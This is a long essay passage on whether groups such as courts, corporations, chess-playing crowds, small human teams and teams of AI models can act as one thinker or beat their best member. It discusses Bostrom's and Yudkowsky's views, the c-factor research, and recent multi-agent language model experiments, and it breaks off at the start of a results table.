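In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit takes the dilemma as a reason to think that some groups really are agents. In an example from his work with List, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Its members may dislike the cuts, but the party's earlier promises give it a reason to make them. Reading a disciplined party's manifesto may therefore be a better way to predict what it will do than polling its members.

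A sceptic will answer that the members know about the promises and choose to keep them, just as the judges choose to follow their court's procedure. On this view, the members' votes and their attitudes to the rules explain the result. Flanagan (2017) instead argues that a group's intentions must follow from its members' attitudes by some rule, such as majority voting, and that the dilemma then shows that group agency is irrational, unlike individual agency. On his account, we should not credit the court with a consistent mind of its own just because its procedure hides the contradiction.

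The dilemma shows that "the court thinks he is liable" can't simply mean that most of the judges think so. That is enough to call some groups agents with views of their own, in the modest sense that they keep their commitments consistent and act on them. It doesn't show that these views are anything more than the judges, their votes and their rules, or that the group is a general intelligence. Whether groups are conscious is a separate question. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

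### Four conditions for one thinker

The sceptic also makes a more practical objection that many groups have no single goal, memory or point of decision. If a company's sales department promises a customer a delivery date that its engineers know is impossible, it is hard to say what the company believes. People also forget and have conflicting desires, but a person's memories and desires belong to one brain, which controls one body. Rupert thinks that cognition requires such a lasting, integrated set of mechanisms, and he considers it an open question whether any group has one.

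Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024), in *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, count a group as an agent to the extent that it has shared higher-level goals and acts as a collective. The navigation team and the court suggest two more requirements, memory and error correction. Together they give four conditions for treating a group as one thinker:

1. **Shared goal.** The members work towards a common outcome, even when they would each prefer something slightly different.
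2. **Shared memory.** What one part of the group learns or decides remains available to the others and affects what they do later.
3. **Error correction.** The group notices its mistakes and contradictions, and fixes them.
4. **Ability to act.** The group can turn a decision into coordinated action.

All four are matters of degree, and meeting them more fully doesn't always make a group more capable. Bingley and colleagues imagine plane crash survivors on a desert island, who do best if they can act alone, in small parties or as a unit, depending on the situation. If they always acted as a unit, no one would wander off and find water.

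A small team can meet all four conditions, at least for a while. The navigators want to bring the ship in safely. They keep a chart and a log, and they check each position with a third line. But the officer who directs the ship's movements uses the team's results to make his own decisions, so the best candidate for a single thinker is the team and the officer together. Four strangers in a laboratory are a weaker case, because an experimenter gave them their goal and they may have no shared memory beyond the past half-hour.

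Societies vary more. A well-run state has laws, archives, courts that overturn bad decisions and officials who carry out good ones, though its citizens may agree on little beyond wanting it to survive. Humanity has a far larger memory, and its scientists correct many of its errors, but it rarely has a shared goal, and no institution can decide on behalf of everyone. It comes closest to acting as one group when states cooperate on a particular project, such as eradicating smallpox.

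Twitter has an enormous memory but does poorly on the other conditions. Casadei notes that a group may owe its unity to a shared purpose or merely to some internal or external cause. Twitter is mostly the second type of group, because people use the same software for different and often opposed ends. Users correct one another constantly, but a false post can keep spreading after someone has refuted it. When some of them organise a boycott or raise money, the campaign is acting rather than the network. The company that runs Twitter comes much closer to meeting all four conditions, but it is a different group with far fewer members.

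## The view that groups fall short of what one superior mind could do

Even a company with a shared goal, a good memory and ways to catch its own mistakes may be a poor guide to a mind far more capable than any human's. People who take this view don't deny that groups are intelligent. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky grants that corporations can use general intelligence because they consist of people who have it, but he argues that hiring more people isn't like building a better mind.

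### Faster, more numerous or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes three ways a system could greatly surpass the human mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, illustrates these with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence could do whatever a human mind can, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's example of a computer emulation of a human brain. Running at ten thousand times normal speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

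Under Bostrom's definition, which the EA Forum uses, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its overall performance in many very general domains far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Its designers could improve it by adding members or organising them better.

A quality superintelligence could do kinds of thinking that people can't manage in practice, just as people can do kinds of thinking that other animals can't. For example, a thousand chimpanzees could not write a contract even if they had a thousand years.

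Of the kinds of superintelligence, corporations come close only to the collective kind. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because these jobs can be divided into parts that individual people can handle. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. Corporations also fall short of collective superintelligence, because Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than any existing group.

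How much a group gains from extra members depends on the task. Ten clerks can add a thousand numbers almost ten times as fast as one, since each can take a hundred, but they can't divide up a weather forecast this way if each day's weather depends on the day before. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, therefore distinguishes how much work a company can complete from how quickly it can respond to something new. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shop employee who tries to stop a thief. He acts no faster than anyone else would, and any thinking the company contributed, such as by setting procedures and incentives, may have happened months or years earlier.

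These limits apply to what a group can do directly. Bostrom allows that each kind of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so a group that lacked quality superintelligence might still invent it.

### Mistakes that outsiders can see

Yudkowsky's main argument depends on his standard of instrumental efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines it relative to an observer, so an agent is efficient relative to you if you can never think of a better strategy for its goals, even if someone else can. A good chess program is like this for an ordinary player. If it makes a move that looks foolish, you should conclude that you have missed something, not that the program has blundered. The argument is roughly:

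1. A superintelligence would be instrumentally efficient relative to all of us.
2. People can often see how a corporation could do better by its own goals.
3. So corporations are not instrumentally efficient, and therefore not superintelligences.

As evidence of such visible mistakes, Yudkowsky notes that a company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had long considered a mistake. The error persisted because the investors couldn't profit by correcting it. He adds that if companies were efficient, we could get the best nuclear power station imaginable by paying one of them under a sufficiently well-designed contract.

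A rise in the share price is only weak evidence, because investors may be wrong about the new chief executive too, but Yudkowsky doesn't need strong evidence. We can't dismiss an experienced engineer out of hand for claiming that her employer could do 10 per cent better, the way we could dismiss an uncle who claims he can reliably predict 10 per cent monthly changes in the share prices of large companies.

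The claim that a superintelligence must be efficient is easier to doubt. Yudkowsky writes that an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain is almost surely superintelligent, but his argument depends on the converse, that a superintelligent agent is efficient. His chess example suggests that this is false, because the programs he describes played far better than any human, yet a grandmaster might still have found a better move. One reader objects in a comment on the article that efficiency amounts to being smarter than people in every way, whereas we usually talk about systems that are smarter in some ways. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be efficient because it could follow any reasoning we might use to correct it, and so could correct itself. That is plausible for a very powerful mind, but it makes efficiency a feature of the strongest superintelligences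 rather than a minimum requirement.

Yudkowsky's text also appears as a comment on AI Impacts' essay about institutions. One person who replied agreed that corporations are not efficient relative to the best human institutions, such as markets, but called efficiency "a relative attribute, not an absolute one". This person hopes to learn from cases in which people tried to constrain an institution that later became efficient relative to them.

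Since Yudkowsky's definition is relative too, the disagreement is about whom to compare a group with. He chooses all of humanity, which makes sense for someone who wants to know whether people could outwit an AI. It is a harsh test for a company of a thousand people, because outsiders outnumber them by millions to one and only one outsider has to see the mistake. We should compare a group with one of its members if we want to find out how far it surpasses them. If a trainee at an airline cannot improve its timetable in any way, the airline is efficient relative to her in that domain. But Yudkowsky thinks corporations are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and often worse than their chief executive. If he is right, few corporations are efficient relative to their best member, except at narrow tasks.

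### The best idea in the room

Yudkowsky thinks corporations do much better at some tasks than at others because only some tasks divide well. Boeing can design an airliner better than any one of its engineers could because many people can work on it in parallel. If a company the size of Microsoft had needed to play Go in 2010, it could have found its strongest player, but it probably wouldn't have played much better than that person.

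Miles uses a simple model to explain why. In it, a company needs one good idea, so it collects one suggestion from each person and always picks the best. The quality of the suggestions follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds score between 80 and 120.

| People making suggestions | Expected score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
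| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | about 228 |

Miles quotes smaller gains, such as 25 per cent for a hundred people, but the figures in the table follow from the mean and spread he assumes. Either way, each tenfold increase in people adds less than the one before. The model also overestimates the company, because colleagues with similar training tend to have the same ideas, and somebody has to recognise the best one.

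Even experts can fail to recognize a great idea. In 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo played its now famous 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, a commentator thought it was a mistake. Miles doubts that a company of human players would have chosen the move even if someone had suggested it. A group can sometimes test ideas instead of judging them in advance, as engineers do when they launch a rocket to see whether it explodes, but such tests are expensive.

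Miles concludes that such a team will never think of an idea that no human could think of. Like pass@n, this limit assumes that the team only picks among separate suggestions. He accepts that specialists can together design a better rocket than any of them could alone, but he counts this as broader rather than higher intelligence. Yet the complete rocket design is itself an idea that no single member had. His limit therefore applies only to problems that people can't divide or solve by combining partial ideas, and it is unclear how many important problems are like that. Experiments in which teams outperform their best member are relevant to this question, as is a famous game of chess.

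### Kasparov versus the World

On 21 June 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, began an online game against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that the vote probably grew quickly to about 5,000. Microsoft, which hosted the game, had reason to fear an easy win for Kasparov, because the former world champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten online voters in 1996. It therefore recruited four young players as coaches: Étienne Bacrot (16), Florin Felecan (19), Irina Krush (15) and Elisabeth Pähtz (14).

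According to Krush and Regan (1999), in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, the website published Kasparov's move every other day at 3 p.m., together with the reply that each coach recommended. People voted by email until 9 the next morning, and the site announced the winning move that afternoon.

According to Marko and Haworth, between 90 and 95 per cent of voters saw only the coaches' moves. The rest gathered on a bulletin board, where a core of 10 to 20 respected analysts emerged. Several grandmasters also helped, including Alexander Khalifman, who won the world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation, during a break from the game. Krush became the link between the analysts and the voters. She kept a record of suggested moves and the replies that refuted them, so that people didn't repeat each other's work and could see why she favoured a move.

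Krush's influence began with the tenth move, when she found a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game. She showed it to her trainers, posted it on the bulletin board and got Pähtz to recommend it too. It won 53 per cent of the vote, and Kasparov called it "an important contribution to chess". From then until the 50th move, the voters followed Krush every time, even when the other three coaches all agreed on a different move. In one of those cases, her choice won by 42.61 per cent to 42.14.

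After 50 moves each, seven pieces remained and the position was a draw with best play, though nobody could prove it at the time. The team's organisation then began to fail. On move 51, the vote went against the analysts' choice, and some people claimed to have rigged it. Microsoft replied that this was impossible, but one participant then showed that he could supply 5 per cent of the votes by himself. The position was still a draw on move 54, when Krush and others on the bulletin board recommended a pawn move that allowed Kasparov a forced win. The team played it, although the other three coaches had recommended queen moves. Later computer analysis established that either queen move would have held the draw.

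On move 58, an email failure delayed Krush's recommendation, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. Some voters then protested by voting to give away the queen. That move won the vote, but Microsoft annulled the result because of ballot stuffing. On 22 October, Kasparov announced a forced checkmate that a computer had found, and 51 per cent of the voters chose to resign. Kasparov had sometimes consulted two other grandmasters, and he admitted afterwards that he had been reading the team's public discussions.

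### Other ways to organise a crowd

Yudkowsky cites Kasparov's win as support for his claim that groups play little better than their strongest member, but the win doesn't test that claim because Kasparov wasn't on the team. A fairer test would have been for Khalifman to play Kasparov alone under the same conditions. Kasparov said he spent more time analysing this game than any other, which suggests the team was a much harder opponent than its 15-year-old leader would have been by herself.

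The moves partly support Miles. Several of the best ideas, including Krush's queen move, came from individuals, and the voters only chose among them. But the analysts also improved on individuals' suggestions. On move 19, for example, they found a flaw in the analysis of a group of Russian grandmasters and persuaded the voters to play something else.

On move 54, three of the four coaches found a drawing move, but the team did not play one. Two of the three had chosen the same move, so a simple vote among the coaches would have saved the draw. But such a vote would also have overruled Krush on the moves where she stood alone, and the published commentary, some of it her own, praises her choices there. The team needed a way to tell when its best analyst was wrong, which is again the problem of recognition.

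A crowd did better in 2025, when about 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the best-known player in modern chess, to a draw in a game that lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). They played freestyle chess, which randomises the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The crowd nearly lost a piece on move five, when 35 per cent voted for a blunder that came within 700 votes of being played (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The players later became more organised with the help of five coaches. They listed moves that might lose the game, anticipated Carlsen's options and agreed on replies. Carlsen said that they hadn't chosen the most enterprising moves but that, after the opening, "they didn't give me a single chance".

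This is not a controlled comparison, because the opponents, rules and coaches all differed, and a voter at home could have consulted a chess program much stronger than Carlsen. Karpov won easily, Kasparov won with great effort and Carlsen only drew, so any one of these games is a poor guide to the limit of what a crowd can do. Still, none of the three crowds won, and Carlsen's description suggests that the last was better at avoiding mistakes than at finding brilliant moves. Even beating every champion would show only that a crowd was good at chess.

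### Ten thousand average physicists

AISafety.info similarly suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, and that Einstein succeeded because he was "thinking on a qualitatively higher level". It offers no evidence for this, and nobody can test it by rerunning the history of physics.

Suppose the physicists work separately. If each has an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of finding the theory, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@n) is about 63 per cent. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance, it is about 0.001 per cent. We don't know which figure is closer to the truth. Collaboration could raise the chance of success if the physicists solve different parts of the problem, or lower it if they all follow the same fashionable approach.

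Einstein had help with general relativity. His friend Marcel Grossmann introduced him to the mathematics of curved space, which others had developed, and David Hilbert was also working on the theory's equations in late 1915. So people could divide at least some of the work. But Hilbert was building on Einstein's ideas, and neither he nor Grossmann was an average scientist. Their involvement is evidence that Einstein needed other people, but not that ordinary physicists could have replaced him.

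A reader's comment on *Superintelligence 5* claims that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, roughly cancelling out the growth in the number of scientists. If so, the extra scientists barely increased the rate of significant advances. But the figures are the reader's own estimates from lists of such advances, and others in the discussion suggest different reasons for a decline. The easiest discoveries may have come first. One physicist describes how a simple experiment on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, was worth a Nobel Prize, while a publishable experiment a few years later was "insanely hard". Scientists also have limited time to read each other's work, so important results may go unnoticed. We can't tell from counts of famous discoveries whether the cause is one of these or a shortage of scientists like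 Einstein.

Researchers could come closer by taking problems that an exceptional mathematician had solved but not yet published and giving them to teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 average mathematicians, organised in several different ways. The claim about Einstein would become more plausible if the teams' success rate levelled off far below the exceptional mathematician's, and less plausible if it kept rising with team size or improved greatly with better organisation. Independent discoveries, such as Newton's and Leibniz's of calculus, provide some evidence about whether a particular genius was indispensable, but they are less informative about average scientists because the rivals were usually exceptional too.

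One reader of AISafety.info's article thinks that many human-level minds could emulate a greater one if they were organised cleverly enough. This is right in principle, because people with pencils and paper could carry out the steps of any computer program, including one more intelligent than they were. If an answer took a quadrillion arithmetic operations, eight billion people doing one a second would need about 35 hours, even if nobody had to wait for anyone else's result. But someone would first have to write the program, and the people doing the sums would contribute almost none of its intelligence. Real organisations depend on their members' judgement, and no known way of organising people reliably turns ordinary judgement into Einstein's.

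## Whether a small team has a general ability and beats its best member

Researchers can put four strangers in a room, give them a series of tasks and compare them with people working alone. Such experiments test two claims. The first is that teams have a general ability, so that a team that does well at one task tends to do well at others. The second is that a team can outperform its best member. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, and *Collective intelligence in teams*, a 2022 review, treats work on them as separate streams of research.

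### The c factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, g, which usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in people's scores on a varied set of tests. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley et al., 2010) reports two studies that tested for a similar factor, c, in the scores of groups.

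In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed as a group. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task.

The first factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation between groups in the first study and 44 per cent in the second, well within the usual range for g. The next factor accounted for only 18 and 20 per cent. But these percentages make the correlations between tasks seem stronger than they were. In the first study, the average correlation between two tasks was 0.28. If five tasks all correlate at r, the first factor accounts for (1 + 4r)/5 of the variation, which is 42 per cent when r is 0.28 and still 20 per cent when r is zero. When Woolley's team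 used a method that excludes variation specific to a single task, the first factor's share fell to 31 and 35 per cent.

Some tasks also correlated much more strongly with c than others. A group's c score correlated 0.86 with its score on the visual puzzles and 0.80 with its typing, but only 0.42 with its moral reasoning and 0.38 with its brainstorming. A high c score is therefore a poor guide to how well a group brainstorms.

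Checkers was a better test of generality, because the researchers had not used it to calculate c. Groups with higher c scores did better at it (r = 0.52), but the average intelligence of a group's members had no clear relationship with the result (r = 0.18). Typing scores alone predicted the checkers results nearly as well as c did (r = 0.44).

In the second study, 63 people also attempted the design task alone, and the more intelligent ones tended to do better (r = 0.33). When groups did the same task, c predicted the result, but their members' average intelligence did not do so reliably (r = 0.18). This suggests that success in a group depends on something besides the abilities that help a person working alone, although with samples of this size the difference between 0.33 and 0.18 could easily be chance.

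Across both studies, c correlated only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. It correlated 0.26 with the members' social sensitivity, measured by a test in which people judge what someone is feeling from a picture of their eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower c scores. Groups with more women had higher scores, largely because the women did better on the eyes test. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, a follow-up from 2014, found that the eyes test predicted c equally well for groups that met online and face to face, so the test probably measures more than skill at reading faces.

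### How well the c factor has held up

In a 2017 paper, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the published data and concluded that the evidence for a single general factor was weak. In another paper that year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported new studies, which found that members' IQ explained most of the differences between groups, while turn-taking and the share of women did not help explain them.

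Woolley's first study may have understated how much the members' intelligence matters. Their average score correlated only 0.19 with their group's success even on the visual puzzles, which resemble those in many IQ tests. Either working together changed the results a great deal, or the individual scores were noisy, which would pull the correlation towards zero. The study also had only 40 groups, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.47.

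Groups' scores on different tasks could also correlate without any general ability if bored groups do badly at everything. Woolley's team found that motivation, satisfaction and group cohesion did not predict c, which counts against this explanation, although people don't always admit to boredom.

A much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, c. The way a group worked together was the best predictor of c, about twice as important as its members' individual skill, and the group's make-up came third. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on her earlier work, but it found a larger role for individual skill than her first results suggested.

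How well c predicts success on tasks outside the original set matters more to the question of general ability. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found an average correlation of 0.26 across 857 groups, half of what Woolley's team had found with checkers. This means c accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in success on those tasks. The studies behind 491 of the groups did not control for members' individual intelligence, which may explain part of that 7 per cent.

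The claim that social skills explain c has weaker support. *High-performing teams*, a study from 2024, found no significant relationship between c and turn-taking, social perceptiveness or the share of women, though conscientious members did seem to help. The study also cites meta-analyses in which the average intelligence of a group's members correlated 0.31 with its performance. That is slightly higher than Rowe and colleagues' figure for c, although the tasks were different. Testing members separately might therefore predict a new team's performance as well as testing them together.

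The evidence still supports a modest tendency for groups that do well at one laboratory task to do well at others. Part of this tendency comes from the members' own ability and part probably comes from how they work together, but researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

Even a strong c factor would only rank groups against other groups. If a hundred teams all handled disagreement so badly that each scored 20 points below its best member on every task, the teams with the cleverest members would still score highest on every task and the c factor would be large. Yet every team would do better if its best member worked alone.

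### Teams that beat their best member

The strongest evidence that a small team can outperform its best member comes from a code-breaking puzzle. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) gave it to individuals and to groups of two to five people. Each of the letters A to J stands for a different digit, and the solvers must work out which. On each turn they propose a sum in letters, such as A + D, and receive the answer in letters. If the answer is BB, B must be 1, because two different digits can't add up to 20 or more.

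Groups of three, four and five solved the puzzle in fewer turns than the best of the same number of people working alone. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals. These comparisons are demanding because the best individual is chosen after everyone has finished, so the individuals benefit from any luck. The groups also proposed more complicated sums, which reveal more about the code per turn.

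The puzzle suits groups because anyone who makes a correct inference can prove it to the others in a sentence. According to Pappu and colleagues' summary of research on human teams, a team can match or exceed its best member when its members can tell who the expert is and demonstrate that an answer is correct. If the members don't know who the expert is, the team usually does better than its average member but worse than its best.

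Groups do less well when researchers count the working time of every member. In an experiment by Donald Taylor and William Faust in 1952, individuals, pairs and groups of four played Twenty Questions, in which players identify an object by asking yes-or-no questions. Pairs and groups of four needed fewer questions than individuals. Groups of four failed less often than pairs but used about as many questions. Individuals used the least working time when it was measured in person-minutes, so that five minutes of work by a group of four counted as twenty.

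Whether a group beats the best individual can depend on how complex the task is and on whether efficiency or solution quality is measured. Almaatouq and colleagues asked 1,200 people to assign students to dormitory rooms under various constraints, and made the problem harder by adding students, rooms and constraints. On complex versions, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one, but on simple versions they were not. The groups also found better solutions than most individuals, though the highest-scoring individuals still did better.

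### From 16 per cent to 83 per cent

How a team settles on an answer can matter more than how much its members know. Suppose that five people each have an independent 30 per cent chance of solving a problem:

| How the team settles on an answer | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| One member decides alone | 30% |
| An answer needs three of the five votes | 16% |
| The most common answer wins, and no two wrong answers match | 54% |
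| Someone always recognises a right answer (pass@n) | 83% |

In the second row, at least three members have to be right, which has a chance of 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵, or about 16 per cent, so the team would do better to pick a member at random. In the last row, the team fails only if all five members are wrong, so its chance of being right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The third row lies in between because two matching right answers are enough to win. If only one member is right, all five answers differ and the team picks one at random.

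The members are equally capable in every row, so a team can improve greatly just by getting better at recognising correct answers, which is easy on the code-breaking puzzle. But to do better than 83 per cent, the members would have to reach answers together that none of them would have reached alone, and Miles doubts a team can do this.

### Is there anything special about four to eight?

Increasing a team from four people to eight raises the number of pairs from 6 to 28. If each pair has to talk for five minutes a day to stay informed, each person spends 15 minutes a day in these conversations in the smaller team and 35 in the larger one. This is a reason to limit a team's size, but it doesn't imply any particular limit, because eight people could instead hold one meeting together or report to a coordinator.

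Experiments don't point to a common best size either. Three people were enough to beat the best individual on Laughlin's puzzle, and adding a fourth or fifth made little difference. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared teams of three and six on problems such as how to reduce plastic waste. Judges rated the larger human teams' ideas slightly lower, at 0.142 against 0.155, a difference that could be due to chance. Teams of AI models showed the same pattern.

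Much larger teams can also work well. Andrew Mao and colleagues (2016) had teams of up to 32 people map typhoon damage using messages posted online. Team members put in less effort than people working independently, but they collaborated more as the teams grew. The largest teams outperformed the same number of independent workers.

One simulation does favour groups of five. Reia, Amado and Fontanari (2018), in *Agent-based models of collective intelligence*, had simple programs search for the digits that make DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT a correct sum. There are about 3.6 million ways to assign ten digits to the ten letters, and only one is right. At each step, a program either swapped two digits at random or copied one from whichever program was currently closest to a correct sum. Five programs that copied about 96 per cent of the time found the answer with less than a thirtieth of the total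 work that independent programs needed. In large groups, frequent copying badly hurt the search, because many programs adopted the same promising wrong answer and any that moved away from it were soon drawn back by copying those that still held it.

The number five depends on the rules of this simulation, in which the programs couldn't explain why an answer was promising, as people can. But the mechanism is plausible for human groups, which can also settle on a bad idea because everyone has heard it from everyone else.

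The task also limits how much a larger team helps. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. If a fraction p of the work can be divided among workers and the rest has to be done in sequence, s workers can finish at most 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast as one.

| Share of the work that can be divided | Four workers | Eight workers | Unlimited workers |
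|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1 times as fast | 4.7 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.25 |

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave programming tasks to teams of one to five AI models and found that Amdahl's law set a realistic upper limit on their speed. The teams usually fell well short of that limit, even on the tasks that were easiest to divide. A team of eight is therefore worth having for some jobs, but for others four people would do as well. There is no evidence in this research that four to eight people is a special range.

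### Teams of AI models

In experiments on people, researchers can't easily separate the effect of working together from the effect of who is on the team. With AI models, they can run the same model alone and in a team, copy it, and measure exactly how much text it writes.

Pappu and colleagues had teams of four models answer 100 questions from each of five standard tests. The models first answered alone, then discussed the question for four rounds, and finally voted. The researchers chose members of differing ability, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini and several versions of Claude, the most recent of which was Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The scores are percentages:

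| Test | Average member | Best member | Team | Team told each question's expert | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 77.3 | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.3 | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.6 | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 51 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of their best member. These figures exaggerate the shortfall because the "best member" can be a different model on every question, as in the last column of the table. On four of the tests, the teams were only half a point to two points behind the single model that did best overall, which is too small a gap to matter with 100 questions. They clearly lost only on MATH-500, where two members were right less than 40 per cent of the time and could make the vote less accurate.

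When the researchers told the team which member was the expert on each question, the team beat its best member on four of the five tests. But the researchers identified the expert by checking who had done best on that question, so the team had help that a model working alone did not. The team still scored below the figures in the table's last column, so it sometimes ignored a member who was right.

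The researchers examined why in another experiment, which used the older models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Teams had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and one member, the expert, received the reasoning of NASA's experts. The researchers scored each ranking by adding up how many places each item was out of position. On average, the expert alone was out by a total of 15 places, and its team by 25. Telling the team who the expert was made no difference. A team of four experts was out by only 16, so talking did little harm in itself.

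The models kept compromising, which hurt their teams' results. In one discussion, the expert explained that the crew didn't need a heating unit because their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another member acknowledged the point but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place. Teams that compromised more did worse, and teams of eight did worse than teams of four. But compromising also protected teams from sabotage, because it diluted the influence of a member secretly instructed to ruin the ranking, just as it diluted the expert's.

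These results may not carry over to people, because Pappu and colleagues report that human teams reliably match their expert once they know who it is. The experiment still shows that a team can know who has the answer and fail to use it, and that a larger team can do worse even without fatigue, laziness or shyness.

For open-ended problems, how a team discusses ideas can matter more. Hu and colleagues found that a single copy of GPT-4.1 scored 0.253 for creativity, while teams that rated one another's ideas without discussing them scored 0.212. Teams that repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones scored 0.308. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for how much text the teams wrote.

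More recent models still vary a great deal as teammates. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) put 18 models in small teams where a scripted colleague caused trouble, for example by withdrawing from the discussion or pressing for an unsafe shortcut. Each model was scored only on tasks it could solve alone. Models of nearly equal general ability differed by up to 11 points. Gemini 4 Argon came first, but its score fell from 96.8 per cent with a well-behaved colleague to 76.6 per cent with a difficult one. These results fit the idea behind c that working well with others is partly a separate skill, though the scores are for individual members, not whole teams.

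### The equal-budget ladder

A team of four that debates for several rounds may write as much as ten models working alone, so it ought to beat one of them. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, correct for this with a test they call the equal-budget ladder. They count the tokens, or pieces of text, that a team writes and work out how many independent copies of the model the same number would pay for. If a team writes 8,000 tokens and one copy alone writes 1,000, the team has to compete with eight copies. It can reach three levels:

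1. It beats a single copy.
2. It beats a majority vote among the eight copies.
3. It beats their pass@n.

On ordinary questions, the third level is nearly impossible to reach. If each copy is right 80 per cent of the time and errors are independent, pass@n for four copies is already 99.8 per cent. He and colleagues tested four copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on hard science questions. Every copy could see the full question, so a message from one was of little use to the others. Teams that debated were right 89.9 per cent of the time, compared with a pass@n of 94.8 per cent for the same budget. The researchers could not confirm that debating was better than asking one copy once.

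The result changes when each member has only some of the facts. Suppose a committee is choosing a site for a clinic. Everyone knows the first site is the cheapest, but only one member knows it floods, only a second knows no bus goes there, and only a third knows the seller is in a legal dispute. Each member alone would choose the first site, so a majority vote would too. Asking more members separately hardly helps, because if each has a 5 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of four is right (pass@n) is still under 19 per cent.

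He and colleagues used 65 problems of this kind:

| How the four members communicated | Team's accuracy | Pass@n for the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Debated for two rounds | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Debated for three rounds, knowing that the facts were split | 84.1% | 73.2% |
| Passed on their private facts | 95.9% | 64.9% |

The members who debated tended to share conclusions they had drawn from incomplete facts, and the others adopted these conclusions without learning the facts. Just passing on the facts used fewer resources and was far more accurate.

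The group clearly found answers that its members would not have found separately, but this doesn't show that it thinks better than one well-informed member. A single copy with all the facts and the same budget was right 94.2 per cent of the time, about as often as the team. The team had an advantage over its separate members because the researchers had given each of them only some of the facts, and communication let them combine what they knew. Members of human teams often lack each other's knowledge too, since no surgeon can learn everything the anaesthetist knows before an operation.

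Teams can also reach the third level, beating pass@n, when no facts are hidden but there is too much material for any member to read, provided that they divide the work sensibly. In another test, any copy could open any document in a collection, but no copy could read the whole collection. When three copies divided up the reading and a fourth combined their findings, they were right 93 per cent of the time, against a pass@n of about 17 per cent. Copies that organised themselves often opened the same documents and were right only 20 per cent of the time.

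Some teams found a sensible structure on their own. In one experiment on the split-fact problems, each copy of Qwen3.8-27B could read only one message but could give its turn to another copy. In about a third of cases, one copy collected enough turns to read everything and then answered for the group. Allowing these transfers raised accuracy from 49.6 to 67.7 per cent. But the teams used about two-thirds of their tokens on coordination, and they needed as much compute as 21 independent copies. A structure the researchers designed did better with about half the compute. Five other models they tried rarely or never organised themselves this way.

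### Teams that train their successors

He and colleagues also tested whether a team can use its own work to improve the next team. Four copies of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt a set of problems, and an automatic check picks out their successful work. The researchers train the model on this work and test a new team on fresh problems. They keep the new team only if it beats the previous one. No human marks the answers, but the automatic checks bring in information from outside the team. For example, on PlanBench, which involves planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks, a program can check whether a plan works.

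| Generation | Team's accuracy on PlanBench | One member's final plan | Team's lead |
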